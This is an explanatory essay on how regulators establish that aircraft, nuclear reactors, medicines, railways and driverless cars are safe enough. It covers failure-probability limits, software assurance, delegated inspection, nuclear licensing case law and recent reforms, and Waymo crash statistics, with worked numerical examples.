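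The FAA rejects calculations like the one for the valve because it considers them unreliable. Engineers would have to wait ten billion hours, on average, to see one failure, so the figure has to come from a theoretical model. If the model leaves something out, such as a defect in one batch of metal, nothing else protects the passengers.

A second valve makes the problem easier. Suppose each valve fails once in 100,000 hours, which service records can confirm. If the failures are independent and both valves work at take-off, the chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is

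10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is as good as the original valve was supposed to be, but it depends on two rates that engineers can measure. The weak point is the assumption that the valves fail independently. If just 1 percent of failures have a cause that disables both valves, such as contaminated fluid, the chance of losing both rises 1,000-fold, to about 10⁻⁷.

The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers look for causes that could disable several parts at once, such as a fire, a burst tyre, a loss of power or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. They also inspect each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage parts nearby. This search depends on judgement, and nobody can be sure that it is complete.

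The single-failure rule guards mainly against epistemic uncertainty, meaning gaps in what engineers know, because an engineer can be badly wrong about one part without anyone dying. The probability limit covers the chance that several parts fail together.

As a narrow exception, the agency will disregard a single failure if it is obvious to any knowledgeable, experienced person that it would not occur, for example because it is so physically implausible. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to show this. This rule resembles the view that long odds are not enough to know that a lottery ticket will lose. To rule out a failure completely, an engineer needs a different kind of reason, such as an understanding of why the part cannot break in that way.

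### Software without a failure rate

Redundancy does little to protect against software faults. If three computers run the same program on the same inputs, they will all make the same mistake. Engineers cannot look up the failure rate of a new program, and the FAA accepts that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, so it relies on development assurance. This is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation. The more serious the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be.

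For software, the main standard is DO-178C, which has five levels. Level A is for software whose malfunction could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, and level E is for software with no effect on safety. Developers of level A software have to do more checks, and someone independent has to carry out many of them. The developers must also test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected it, they need one test in which both conditions are true and two more in which a different condition is false each time.

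DO-178C does not assign a failure probability to any of these levels. A program that meets level A has been through the most demanding process, but nobody has shown that it fails less often than once in a billion hours. Downer quotes Rushby's 1993 remark that because we cannot measure "how well we've done", we look at "how hard we tried".

Following the process also does not guarantee that the software's requirements are right. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* describes an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its software blocked reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning, which was supposed to show that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned, so its wheels did not turn, and it ran off the end of the runway. The program met its requirements, but they were wrong. Rushby notes that DO-178C concentrates on whether software is correct,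 while a separate standard, ARP 4754A, covers whether its requirements are safe.

Jackson's main criticism is that no compelling evidence shows that following any particular process makes software dependable. One of his examples is the rule about testing each condition in a decision, which was already in the previous version of the standard, DO-178B. He says the rule is extremely costly and that studies have yet to confirm its benefits. He also notes that American researchers can use records of about 40,000 road deaths a year to learn which design features of cars are dangerous, but the software industry collects almost no comparable data. He wants developers to provide direct evidence that each system has the properties that matter for safety.

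Rushby suggests how evidence about a process could be enough. In the model of software failure described earlier, confidence that a program has no faults is also confidence that it will never fail, and good development could supply that confidence. Flights without failures then reduce the remaining doubt. Rushby cites a result by Strigini and Povyakalo for programs that we are at least 90 percent confident have no faults. Roughly, 10,000 flights without a failure can support confidence in the next 90,000, even under the most pessimistic assumptions about how often a faulty program fails. Test flights can therefore justify the first period of service, which can then justify a longer one.

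This explains how regulators could reasonably expect very few failures without measuring a failure rate. It does not show that following DO-178C justifies 90 percent confidence, a kind of claim Jackson doubts. Even at 90 percent confidence, Rushby points out, regulators who approve ten types of aircraft should expect one to have faulty software. The regulators would then depend on the faults being rare or harmless enough to be found in time, or on other parts of the design to contain them.

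### Manufacturers' engineers as inspectors

The FAA delegates much of the work of judging this evidence to engineers on the manufacturers' payroll. Downer describes how the agency deputises these designated engineering representatives to oversee tests and check calculations on its behalf. They usually have 15 to 20 years of experience.

Congress first authorised delegation in the 1920s, and its use grew as aircraft became more complex. In 1980 there were about three designees for each member of the FAA's certification staff, and by 1992 there were eleven. A year later, the General Accounting Office, which audits government agencies for Congress, concluded that designees were doing 90 to 95 percent of all regulatory activities.

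Delegation saves the FAA money, but Downer argues that the agency would need the manufacturers' engineers even with an unlimited budget, because outsiders lack their close familiarity with the technology. His example is a test in which engineers fire birds into a running engine at 200 knots. Critics wanted 250 knots, the maximum speed allowed below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster test would be less severe, because of how the fan blades slice the bird. The Airline Pilots Association questioned whether anyone had proved this. Settling this dispute over one setting in one of many tests requires detailed knowledge of the blades.

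Downer concludes that the FAA turns a technical problem into a social one by assessing the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft. It chooses, trains and supervises the designees, and must judge whether they are competent and honest. In 1998 a National Research Council committee recommended that the agency go further, because it thought that examining the technical qualifications and integrity of design organisations would improve safety more than looking for problems in specific designs.

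"In place of" seems too strong for the process as a whole. An FAA engineer can check for herself whether two supposedly independent computers share a power supply. Downer's own evidence also suggests that the agency relies on designees more for some systems than for others. A 1989 internal review of work on the Boeing 747-400 found that the agency delegated least in established fields such as aircraft structures and most for advanced computer systems, where designees handled an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans. His claim is therefore most convincing for new and complex technology, including the software for which regulators have no measured failure rate.

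One objection is that designees have a conflict of interest, because they approve the work of the company that pays them. Official reviews have mostly replied that manufacturers want safe aircraft because crashes reduce sales. After a series of DC-10 accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the aircraft, and its manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. A company whose future depends on a new aircraft is also under pressure to get it approved, and if self-interest were enough to make aircraft safe, there would be little need for certification. But he sees few alternatives to using designees, since an independent regulator would still depend on the manufacturers' knowledge.

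A regulator's belief that an aircraft meets the limit therefore depends partly on her trust in other people. If she learned that managers had pressured a designee to approve a test, that would undermine her justification for the belief, even if every number in the test report were correct.

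## What must be shown before a nuclear reactor may operate?

Under the U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the regulator must find that a nuclear plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before it may operate. The Atomic Energy Commission made these findings until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced it. The rules of both agencies refer to "reasonable assurance" that the plant will run without endangering the public. American law sets no failure rate for reactors comparable to aviation's one in a billion flight hours.

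The Act gives no number for the level of safety a plant must reach, or for how sure the regulator must be that the plant has reached it. The leading court cases are mostly about how sure the regulator must be.

### Permission to build and permission to operate

In 1956 a company applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. Fast breeders, then a new type of reactor, make more fuel than they use. The Atomic Energy Commission issued a provisional construction permit that August, although its advisory committee was at best noncommittal about the reactor's safety. After hearings, the Commission found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate there without undue risk. It also acknowledged that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant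 amounts of radioactive material. Three labour unions sued, and an appeals court ruled that the Commission had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation.

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). It reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve a problem while building the plant. The permit did not commit the Commission to allowing operation. The company would first have to file a full report on the reactor's hazards, and the advisory committee would have to investigate and report publicly. The Commission would then have to make a definite finding of safety, which the unions could challenge in court. Even after that, the operators could raise the power only in steps, with a public hearing at each.

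An unfuelled reactor cannot expose anyone to radiation, so if the Commission was wrong to allow construction, the company would lose its money and nobody would be hurt. The public begins to rely on a reactor only when it runs. The decision therefore fits the view that the evidence we need depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, dissented because he thought the decision to allow construction would influence the later decision to allow operation. By the time the company asked to operate the reactor, it would have spent millions, and, he wrote, "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The company conceded that the law forbade the Commission to consider its investment, and the majority would not assume that officials would exceed their powers. But Douglas was predicting how officials would behave under pressure, and the legal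 prohibition is only weak evidence against that prediction.

*Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* (1980), a law journal note, argued that later practice made the problem worse. If a safety question affected many plants, the NRC's staff could classify it as "generic" and study it separately while construction continued. Opponents of a particular plant then had to show that the question was especially important there. In 1979 a federal appeals court accepted that the pressure to let a finished plant operate "may have practical force in some instances", but refused to presume that officials would neglect their duty.

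### Assurance short of certainty

In the early 1970s the Maine Yankee plant received a 40-year licence to run at full power. Its opponents accepted that it complied with every regulation and that a year at its boundary would expose a person to about as much radiation as a return flight between New York and Los Angeles. Nobody had shown whether doses within the legal limits were harmful. The opponents argued that the Atomic Energy Act still required the regulator to judge explicitly whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

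The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). It held that the Atomic Energy Act does not require "absolute or perfect assurances", which neither technology nor public policy would permit. If a plant complied with the regulations, the regulator could infer that the plant was safe enough, unless someone showed that it presented a special risk. Environmental law also required the regulator to weigh the remaining risks against the benefits, which it had done. In *Nader v. NRC* (1975), a case about emergency cooling systems, the same court quoted the regulator's admission that it did not claim assurance "as an absolute".

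In the Maine Yankee judgment, the D.C. Circuit said it had no occasion to examine possible differences between "adequate protection" and "reasonable assurance", because the parties hardly distinguished the two. The judgment is still sometimes cited, including by *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, as support for the claim that the terms mean the same thing.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but was troubled that researchers might have missed a whole category of harm, or underestimated a known one by orders of magnitude. He thought the best protection might be to suspend a licence if someone showed reason to believe that the plant was more harmful than the regulator had assumed. In Rushby's terms, the regulator would act on a justified belief and stay alert for defeaters. But Bazelon recognised that citizens' groups often cannot afford to gather the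 evidence, and that it is much harder to shut down a running plant than to block a proposed one.

The North Anna case began after builders discovered an inactive geological fault under a partly built plant in Virginia. Opponents wanted the company to rule out every sign that the fault could move. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), a digest of the decision, the court held that reasonable assurance does not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because the regulations would have specified that standard if it applied. It also held that the Act does not require a risk-free site. The court left open whether the regulator needs a "clear preponderance of the evidence". It did not need to decide, because it thought the evidence settled the matter beyond a reasonable doubt. The decomposed rock above the fault had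 not discernibly moved for 500,000 years, and probably not for 200 million.

### Design-basis accidents and defence in depth

Engineers start by assuming that certain accidents will happen, such as the rupture of a large coolant pipe, however reliable they believe the pipe to be. For each of these design-basis accidents, they have to show that the plant's safety equipment would keep the radiation dose outside the plant below a limit. The NRC's newest rules set the limit at 25 rem, according to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. That is about 125 times the dose an average American received in all of 1970, as estimated in the Maine Yankee judgment.

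The method's weakness is that someone has to choose which accidents to consider. In its replies to public comments on the new rules, the NRC (2026) agreed with a commenter who warned that there will always be accident scenarios nobody expected.

Defence in depth is meant to protect people when the analysis is wrong. The NRC's definition, which Lexaris reproduces, calls for at least two independent layers of protection, so that the plant never depends entirely on one layer, "no matter how robust". The 1980 law journal note describes three layers. First, the company builds and runs the plant carefully, with cautious design assumptions. Second, it installs backup equipment because it expects errors and breakdowns anyway. Third, it puts a containment shell around the reactor to hold in radioactive material if the backups fail. Like the aviation rule against catastrophic single failures, defence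 in depth works only if the layers are independent.

### A small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a serious accident would happen. According to EDF Energy's safety documents for a British reactor design, analysts use fault trees to estimate the probability that a safety system fails, and event trees to estimate how often an initial fault leads to core damage.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Its diesel generators should then start, but on one occasion in 500 they all fail. A pump driven by the reactor's own steam can keep the core cool for some hours without them, but it fails one time in ten. If it works, there is still a one in 20 chance that engineers do not restore power before its control batteries run out. The event tree has four branches:

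| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Power restored in time | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.0499 |
| Fail | Works | Yes | Safe | 8.55 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fail | Works | No | Core damage | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fail | Fails | Too late to help | Core damage | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The frequency of core damage from this initial fault is the sum of the last two rows, 1.45 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about once in 69,000 years.

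The figure of one in 500 (0.002) for the generators would come from a fault tree. If there are two generators and each fails to start one time in 50, the chance that both fail independently is one in 2,500 (0.0004). The remaining 0.0016 covers causes that disable both at once, so shared causes account for most of the risk, as they did with the two aircraft valves.

Now suppose the analysts overlooked a flood that comes once in 10,000 years, cuts the outside power and disables both the generators and the pump, much as a tsunami knocked out the backup power at Fukushima in 2011. The flood would add 10⁻⁴ a year to the frequency of core damage, about seven times the total from the tree. The estimate would therefore be far too low even if every number in the table were accurate.

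### Safety goals without the force of law

In a 1986 policy statement, the NRC eventually set out how much risk it considers acceptable. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to an average neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. These goals are usually expressed as about 5 × 10⁻⁷ prompt deaths and 2 × 10⁻⁶ cancer deaths per person per year.

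To compare the example with the first goal, suppose that the containment fails in one core-damage accident in ten, and that a neighbour then has a one in ten chance of dying promptly. Without the flood, the neighbour's yearly risk is

1.45 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.45 × 10⁻⁷

Without the flood, the risk is less than a third of the goal. With the flood, it is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, more than twice the goal, so overlooking a single cause can change whether the reactor meets the goal.

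The NRC says the policy statement "was not a regulation", although it influenced later decisions, such as whether to require improvements at existing plants. In its 2026 replies, the NRC said that companies may use the goals to show that a design is safe enough but may also propose other measures. The agency refused one commenter's request for an "actual number set" of acceptable risk, and said elsewhere that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". It presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the regulations as a whole.

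The flexibility has a practical reason, since a term like "core damage" may not have a clear meaning in a reactor whose fuel is already molten. But the lack of a binding number also makes it harder for an outsider to say that the regulator has approved a plant that is too dangerous.

### The British duty to keep reducing risk

In Britain an operator has to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, even if they are already small. Since *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949, English courts have allowed a company to refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

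Suppose a new pump would lower the yearly chance of a £10 billion accident by one in 100,000 for 40 years. The expected saving is £4 million. If the pump costs £1 million, the operator has to install it. At £6 million it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably still have to install it, because £6 million is not grossly out of proportion to £4 million. At £400 million the operator could refuse. The law sets no exact point between £6 million and £400 million at which the duty ends.

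The company also has to make the argument. The UK government says licence holders have "primary responsibility for safety", and they must show that they follow relevant good practice. They do so in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge the case against its Safety Assessment Principles, which leave much to the inspectors' professional judgement.

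Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, reads one of these principles as requiring the people who decide to run a plant to understand its risks well enough to take responsibility for them. He sees the safety case as their way of showing that they do. He worries that safety cases are becoming a paperwork exercise. If contractors or automated tools write most of a case, it may be coherent and persuasive even though no one at the company understands it.

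### Computers at Sizewell B

The designers of Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast, wanted computers to shut it down in an emergency. A minister told Parliament that this computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, while a secondary system without computers would cover the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). According to another ministerial answer, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, inspectors would not consent to the software's use until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

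ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for inspectors, uses the Sizewell B assessment as a precedent. It allows an operator to claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a computer-based safety system because, much as in aviation, such systems are too complex for traditional methods of assessing reliability. Even this figure would take about 50,000 tests without a failure to demonstrate with 99 percent confidence. The guide does not rule out a better figure if software engineering improves.

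An operator who wants to claim a failure rate much lower than one in ten demands must provide two kinds of evidence. The first is evidence that the developers worked to a very high standard. The second comes from people independent of the supplier, who examine and test the finished software. If they find a significant number of errors, the errors must be corrected, and the operator must also review the development process to make sure that it did not produce similar errors elsewhere.

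The cap also helps to explain the secondary system. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 years and the computers fail once in 10,000 demands, the fault goes unprotected once in ten million years, which may be rare enough. But a fault that occurs every year would go unprotected once in 10,000 years. Adding a secondary system that fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the computers, reduces this to once in ten million years. The operator therefore does not need to convince the inspectors that the software is nearly perfect.

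### The case for loosening the rules

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050 and attributes the industry's decline to regulation. The government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Joe Dominguez, who runs the reactor operator Constellation, complained at the signing that "we're answering silly questions, not the important ones".

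These numbers do not show that the rules were too strict. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*, which reported his remark, also mentions competition from cheap natural gas and high construction costs. The stronger argument is that the money spent on following the rules may buy little safety. The NRC's radiation rules assume that even the smallest dose of radiation carries a proportionate risk of cancer, and they require plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". An operator can therefore spend a great deal to reduce doses that are already far below natural background radiation. If this keeps a reactor from being built and a coal plant runs in its place, the rule could cause more deaths than it prevents.

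The order directed the NRC to replace both the model and the requirement with "science-based" limits. But both sides in the Maine Yankee case acknowledged that a lack of evidence that small doses cause harm is not evidence that they are harmless. Removing the assumption that they cause harm would mean judging who should bear that uncertainty.

Britain's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, led by the economist John Fingleton, made a similar complaint. It found that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear plants, partly because of a culture of excessive caution. It recommended a more proportionate approach to risk and a single commission to make final regulatory decisions. ALARP already allows operators to refuse grossly disproportionate precautions, so the dispute is largely about whether regulators and companies apply the test as intended.

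### What the new American rules change

The NRC's main new framework, Part 53, is optional and took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Under the older rules, probabilistic risk assessment mostly complements other analyses, but K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes it as central to Part 53, where it helps to determine which equipment counts as safety-related and how a plant plans for emergencies. Companies propose their own measures of overall risk, though they must still provide defence in depth. eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026) requires only that these measures meet objectives that the NRC finds acceptable and "provide an appropriate level of safety".

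One commenter told the NRC that the requirement was too subjective to ensure that new reactors would be as safe as existing ones. Others argued that companies could not reasonably be expected to invent and justify a new risk measure in a single application, when the agency had taken years to develop its own. The NRC kept the requirement and promised guidance, which it has since issued in draft.

In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies reuse test data from reactors sponsored by the Departments of Energy and Defense in their licence applications, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Opponents feared that the rule would bypass independent civilian oversight, and the Union of Concerned Scientists was among the sceptics. The agency replied that it would still review every application independently and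 that no safety requirement had changed.

In November, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set strict deadlines for contested hearings, which National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls the most significant change to its procedures since 2004. It also published a rule limiting its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to legally required reviews and "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. In 1961, the Supreme Court cited both the committee's investigation and public hearings as reasons the public could trust the Atomic Energy Commission to judge the breeder reactor properly once it was built.

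Some critics attribute the hurry to demand for electricity from data centres. A White House official mentioned AI data centres when Trump signed his orders. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), published by the AI Now Institute, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue that governments are undermining nuclear regulation for the sake of AI. Their objection would be strongest if officials accepted more risk because of who wants the power. A need for electricity can be a reason to take a known risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

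The reforms leave the words "adequate protection" in the Act, but whether the standard stays the same in practice depends on the people who apply it, and the NRC has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most experienced people were leaving and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". An inexperienced reviewer with a deadline may find reasonable assurance in an application that a more experienced one would have sent back with questions, such as whether a flood could reach the generators.

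## What do regulators of medicines, railways and driverless cars accept?

American law on medical devices also uses the phrase "reasonable assurance", and defines it. Regulators have reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks. A heart valve that kills one recipient in 50 could pass this test if most recipients would otherwise die soon, whereas an airliner could never be useful enough to justify killing passengers at that rate.

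### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Since 1962, Congress has required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to find "substantial evidence" that a drug works before it goes on sale in the United States. The evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, and qualified experts must be able to conclude from it, fairly and responsibly, that the drug has the effect its maker claims. For decades the FDA usually asked for two successful trials. If a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, it has a one in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two. Since 1997 the law has also allowed the FDA to accept a single trial with confirmatory evidence.

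The maker must also test the drug's safety by all reasonably applicable methods, and the FDA weighs the drug's harms against its benefits. The agency might therefore approve a drug with dangerous side effects to treat a deadly cancer but refuse to approve it for headaches.

A drug can be approved without anyone knowing how it works. People took aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it steadies mood. A trial can test whether a drug works without this knowledge because investigators assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random. If patients on the drug recover more often than those on the placebo, by more than chance would explain, the drug is probably the cause.

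A plausible mechanism for how a drug works can mislead doctors. They knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning of sudden death, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which published its main results in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Understanding the mechanism still helps doctors judge questions that a trial didn't test, such as whether a drug tested on adults is likely to be safe for children.

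### What a trial of 3,000 patients can miss

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them suffers liver failure. If the true rate of liver failure is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the trial leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

Statisticians call this the rule of three because, when no case occurs among a large number of patients n, the limit is about 3/n. If two million people then take the drug, up to 2,000 cases of liver failure would be consistent with the trial result.

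The rule applies to harms that would almost never happen without the drug. When a drug makes a common illness more common, a trial can miss much larger effects. Suppose half of 3,000 patients take the drug and half take a placebo, and the drug raises the risk of a heart attack during the trial from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. On average, 15 patients on placebo and 22 or 23 on the drug would have heart attacks. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, so investigators would probably overlook a harm to one patient in 200. They would learn nothing about harms that take ten years to appear, or about kinds of patients they left out.

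Approval therefore comes with a duty to keep monitoring the drug for harm. American manufacturers must report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them, and since 2007 the agency has been able to order further studies of drugs already on sale. Doctors' reports work well for detecting rare and striking harms, such as sudden liver failure in healthy young people, but much less well for detecting extra heart attacks among elderly patients, because no doctor can tell which ones the drug caused.

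### Railways and the accepted reference system

European railway law lets a company avoid estimating the risk of a new system if it can compare it with an old one that is safe enough. Under a 2013 European Union regulation, a company that wants to make a significant change to a railway can show that it has controlled a hazard by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the new system with an existing "reference system", or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body checks the analysis.

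A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and have similar functions and operating conditions to the system being assessed. Suppose a company wants to install signalling equipment that has worked well for 15 years on another line. If the new line is much the same, the company can adopt the old system's safety requirements. But if trains on the new line run twice as fast, the company has to show by other means that the equipment will be at least as safe as on the old line.

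Regulators then don't have to say how many deaths are acceptable, because they use the old railway, which the public already accepts, as the standard. When a company has nothing to compare its system with, the explicit method sets a numerical limit. For technical failures that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the limit is one failure per billion operating hours, the same as in aviation.

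The European test applies to each hazard separately, whereas a French principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), compares whole systems. Suppose an old metro kills three people per billion journeys through drivers' mistakes and one through its doors. A driverless replacement is expected to kill 0.5 through computer faults and two through its doors. The replacement passes the French test because its expected total is 2.5 deaths rather than four, even though its doors are expected to kill twice as many people.

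A comparison with an older system is only as good as the evidence about that system. Most medical devices that the FDA reviews reach the market because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which may have qualified by comparison with an older one. These chains start with devices that were on sale before the law changed in 1976. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine pointed out that nobody had systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of those devices. The railway rule guards against this problem by requiring a reference system that could still win approval.

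### Driverless cars and the careful human driver

British law compares driverless cars with human drivers because no older driverless car has the long record that a reference system needs. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make British roads safer overall. Parliament must approve the principles before any vehicle can be authorised under the Act, and the government plans to submit them in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

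Careful and competent drivers are safer than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on the draft principles, calls zero collisions an unrealistic expectation. It also rejects a standard above careful and competent, partly because nobody has defined one and partly because it would delay the safety benefits.

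The draft principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, instead of setting a crash rate. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This inference is weaker for software than for people, because cars running the same program share any fault that testing missed.

A United Nations regulation for driverless vehicles, adopted on June 24, 2026, uses almost the same human standard. Japan's representative explained in a session recorded by GlobalAutoRegs that the regulation relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. The safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also keep measuring performance after the cars are on the road (UN News, 2026).

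Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, separates these two kinds of evidence. Before it releases a new version of its software, it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether that version is safe enough. It later uses crash statistics to check whether this process works.

### How often driverless cars crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had three crashes that caused serious injury or death, and estimates that average human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. It reports 183 crashes that caused any injury, compared with an estimated 1,024 for human drivers.

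The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

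| Comparison | Human baseline | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | All drivers in the same areas, weighted by where Waymo drives | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | The same, adjusted for unreported crashes | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | Reportable to police | 68% | 60–75% |
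| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | The same | Non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are calculated from its crash counts and treat the human rates as exact, which they are not. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. The human benchmark also varies widely between studies. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend their time, and Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars did better than people on both baselines, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

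Some of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people in the cars to hurt, not from good driving. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. This cannot explain Waymo's 82 percent reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, since its airbags deploy in empty cars too.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human baseline includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo can partly answer the objection about old cars, because a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims for its cars than for recent models with human drivers. Distracted drivers are harder to remove from the baseline because nobody records how many miles people drive while distracted. Suppose bad drivers cover 10 percent of the miles and have half the crashes. The other drivers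 then crash at 56 percent of the average rate, so a fleet with 68 percent fewer crashes than average has only about 42 percent fewer than they do. That would still meet the British standard, but the 10 percent is a guess. Teoh and colleagues themselves warn that a fleet is not "safe" just because it crashes less often than people do.

Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in 50 million Waymo miles, but at the human rate there would have been only about 1.1. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been almost three times the human one. Waymo says that even 271 million miles are too few to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone.

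### How the three standards compare

A comparative standard permits as much danger as people already accept. If they averaged 25 miles per hour, the human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 1.8 million hours. A driverless car that matched them would be in fatal crashes more than five times as often as British regulators once allowed all of an airliner's systems together to cause severe accidents. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the record of human drivers. His argument supports comparing the cars with human drivers, though not necessarily with average ones. Drug trials are also comparative, since they measure a drug against a placebo or another treatment,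 but the harm that the FDA will tolerate depends on the disease.

How much people need to understand why something works depends on how they gather the evidence. A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing why. A railway engineer comparing a new system with an old one has to understand the old one well enough to say which differences matter. Crash statistics require no explanation of how a car drives, but a safety case does, because it is used to argue that a new version will be safe before anyone has experience with it.

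A product's safety record is most informative when the product stays the same. Every patient who takes a medicine takes the same molecule, and a railway company can rely on a reference system's record only if its own system is similar. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software, and the company says that splitting them by version would leave too few miles for firm statistics. The record is therefore better evidence about how Waymo develops software than about the current version.

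Withdrawing approval can be slow even when the law provides for it. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that a further trial confirm its benefit. The trial failed to do so in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw approval until 2023. A railway can't switch off its signalling without stopping its trains, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence before installing it. Robotaxis are easier to take off the road. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later.

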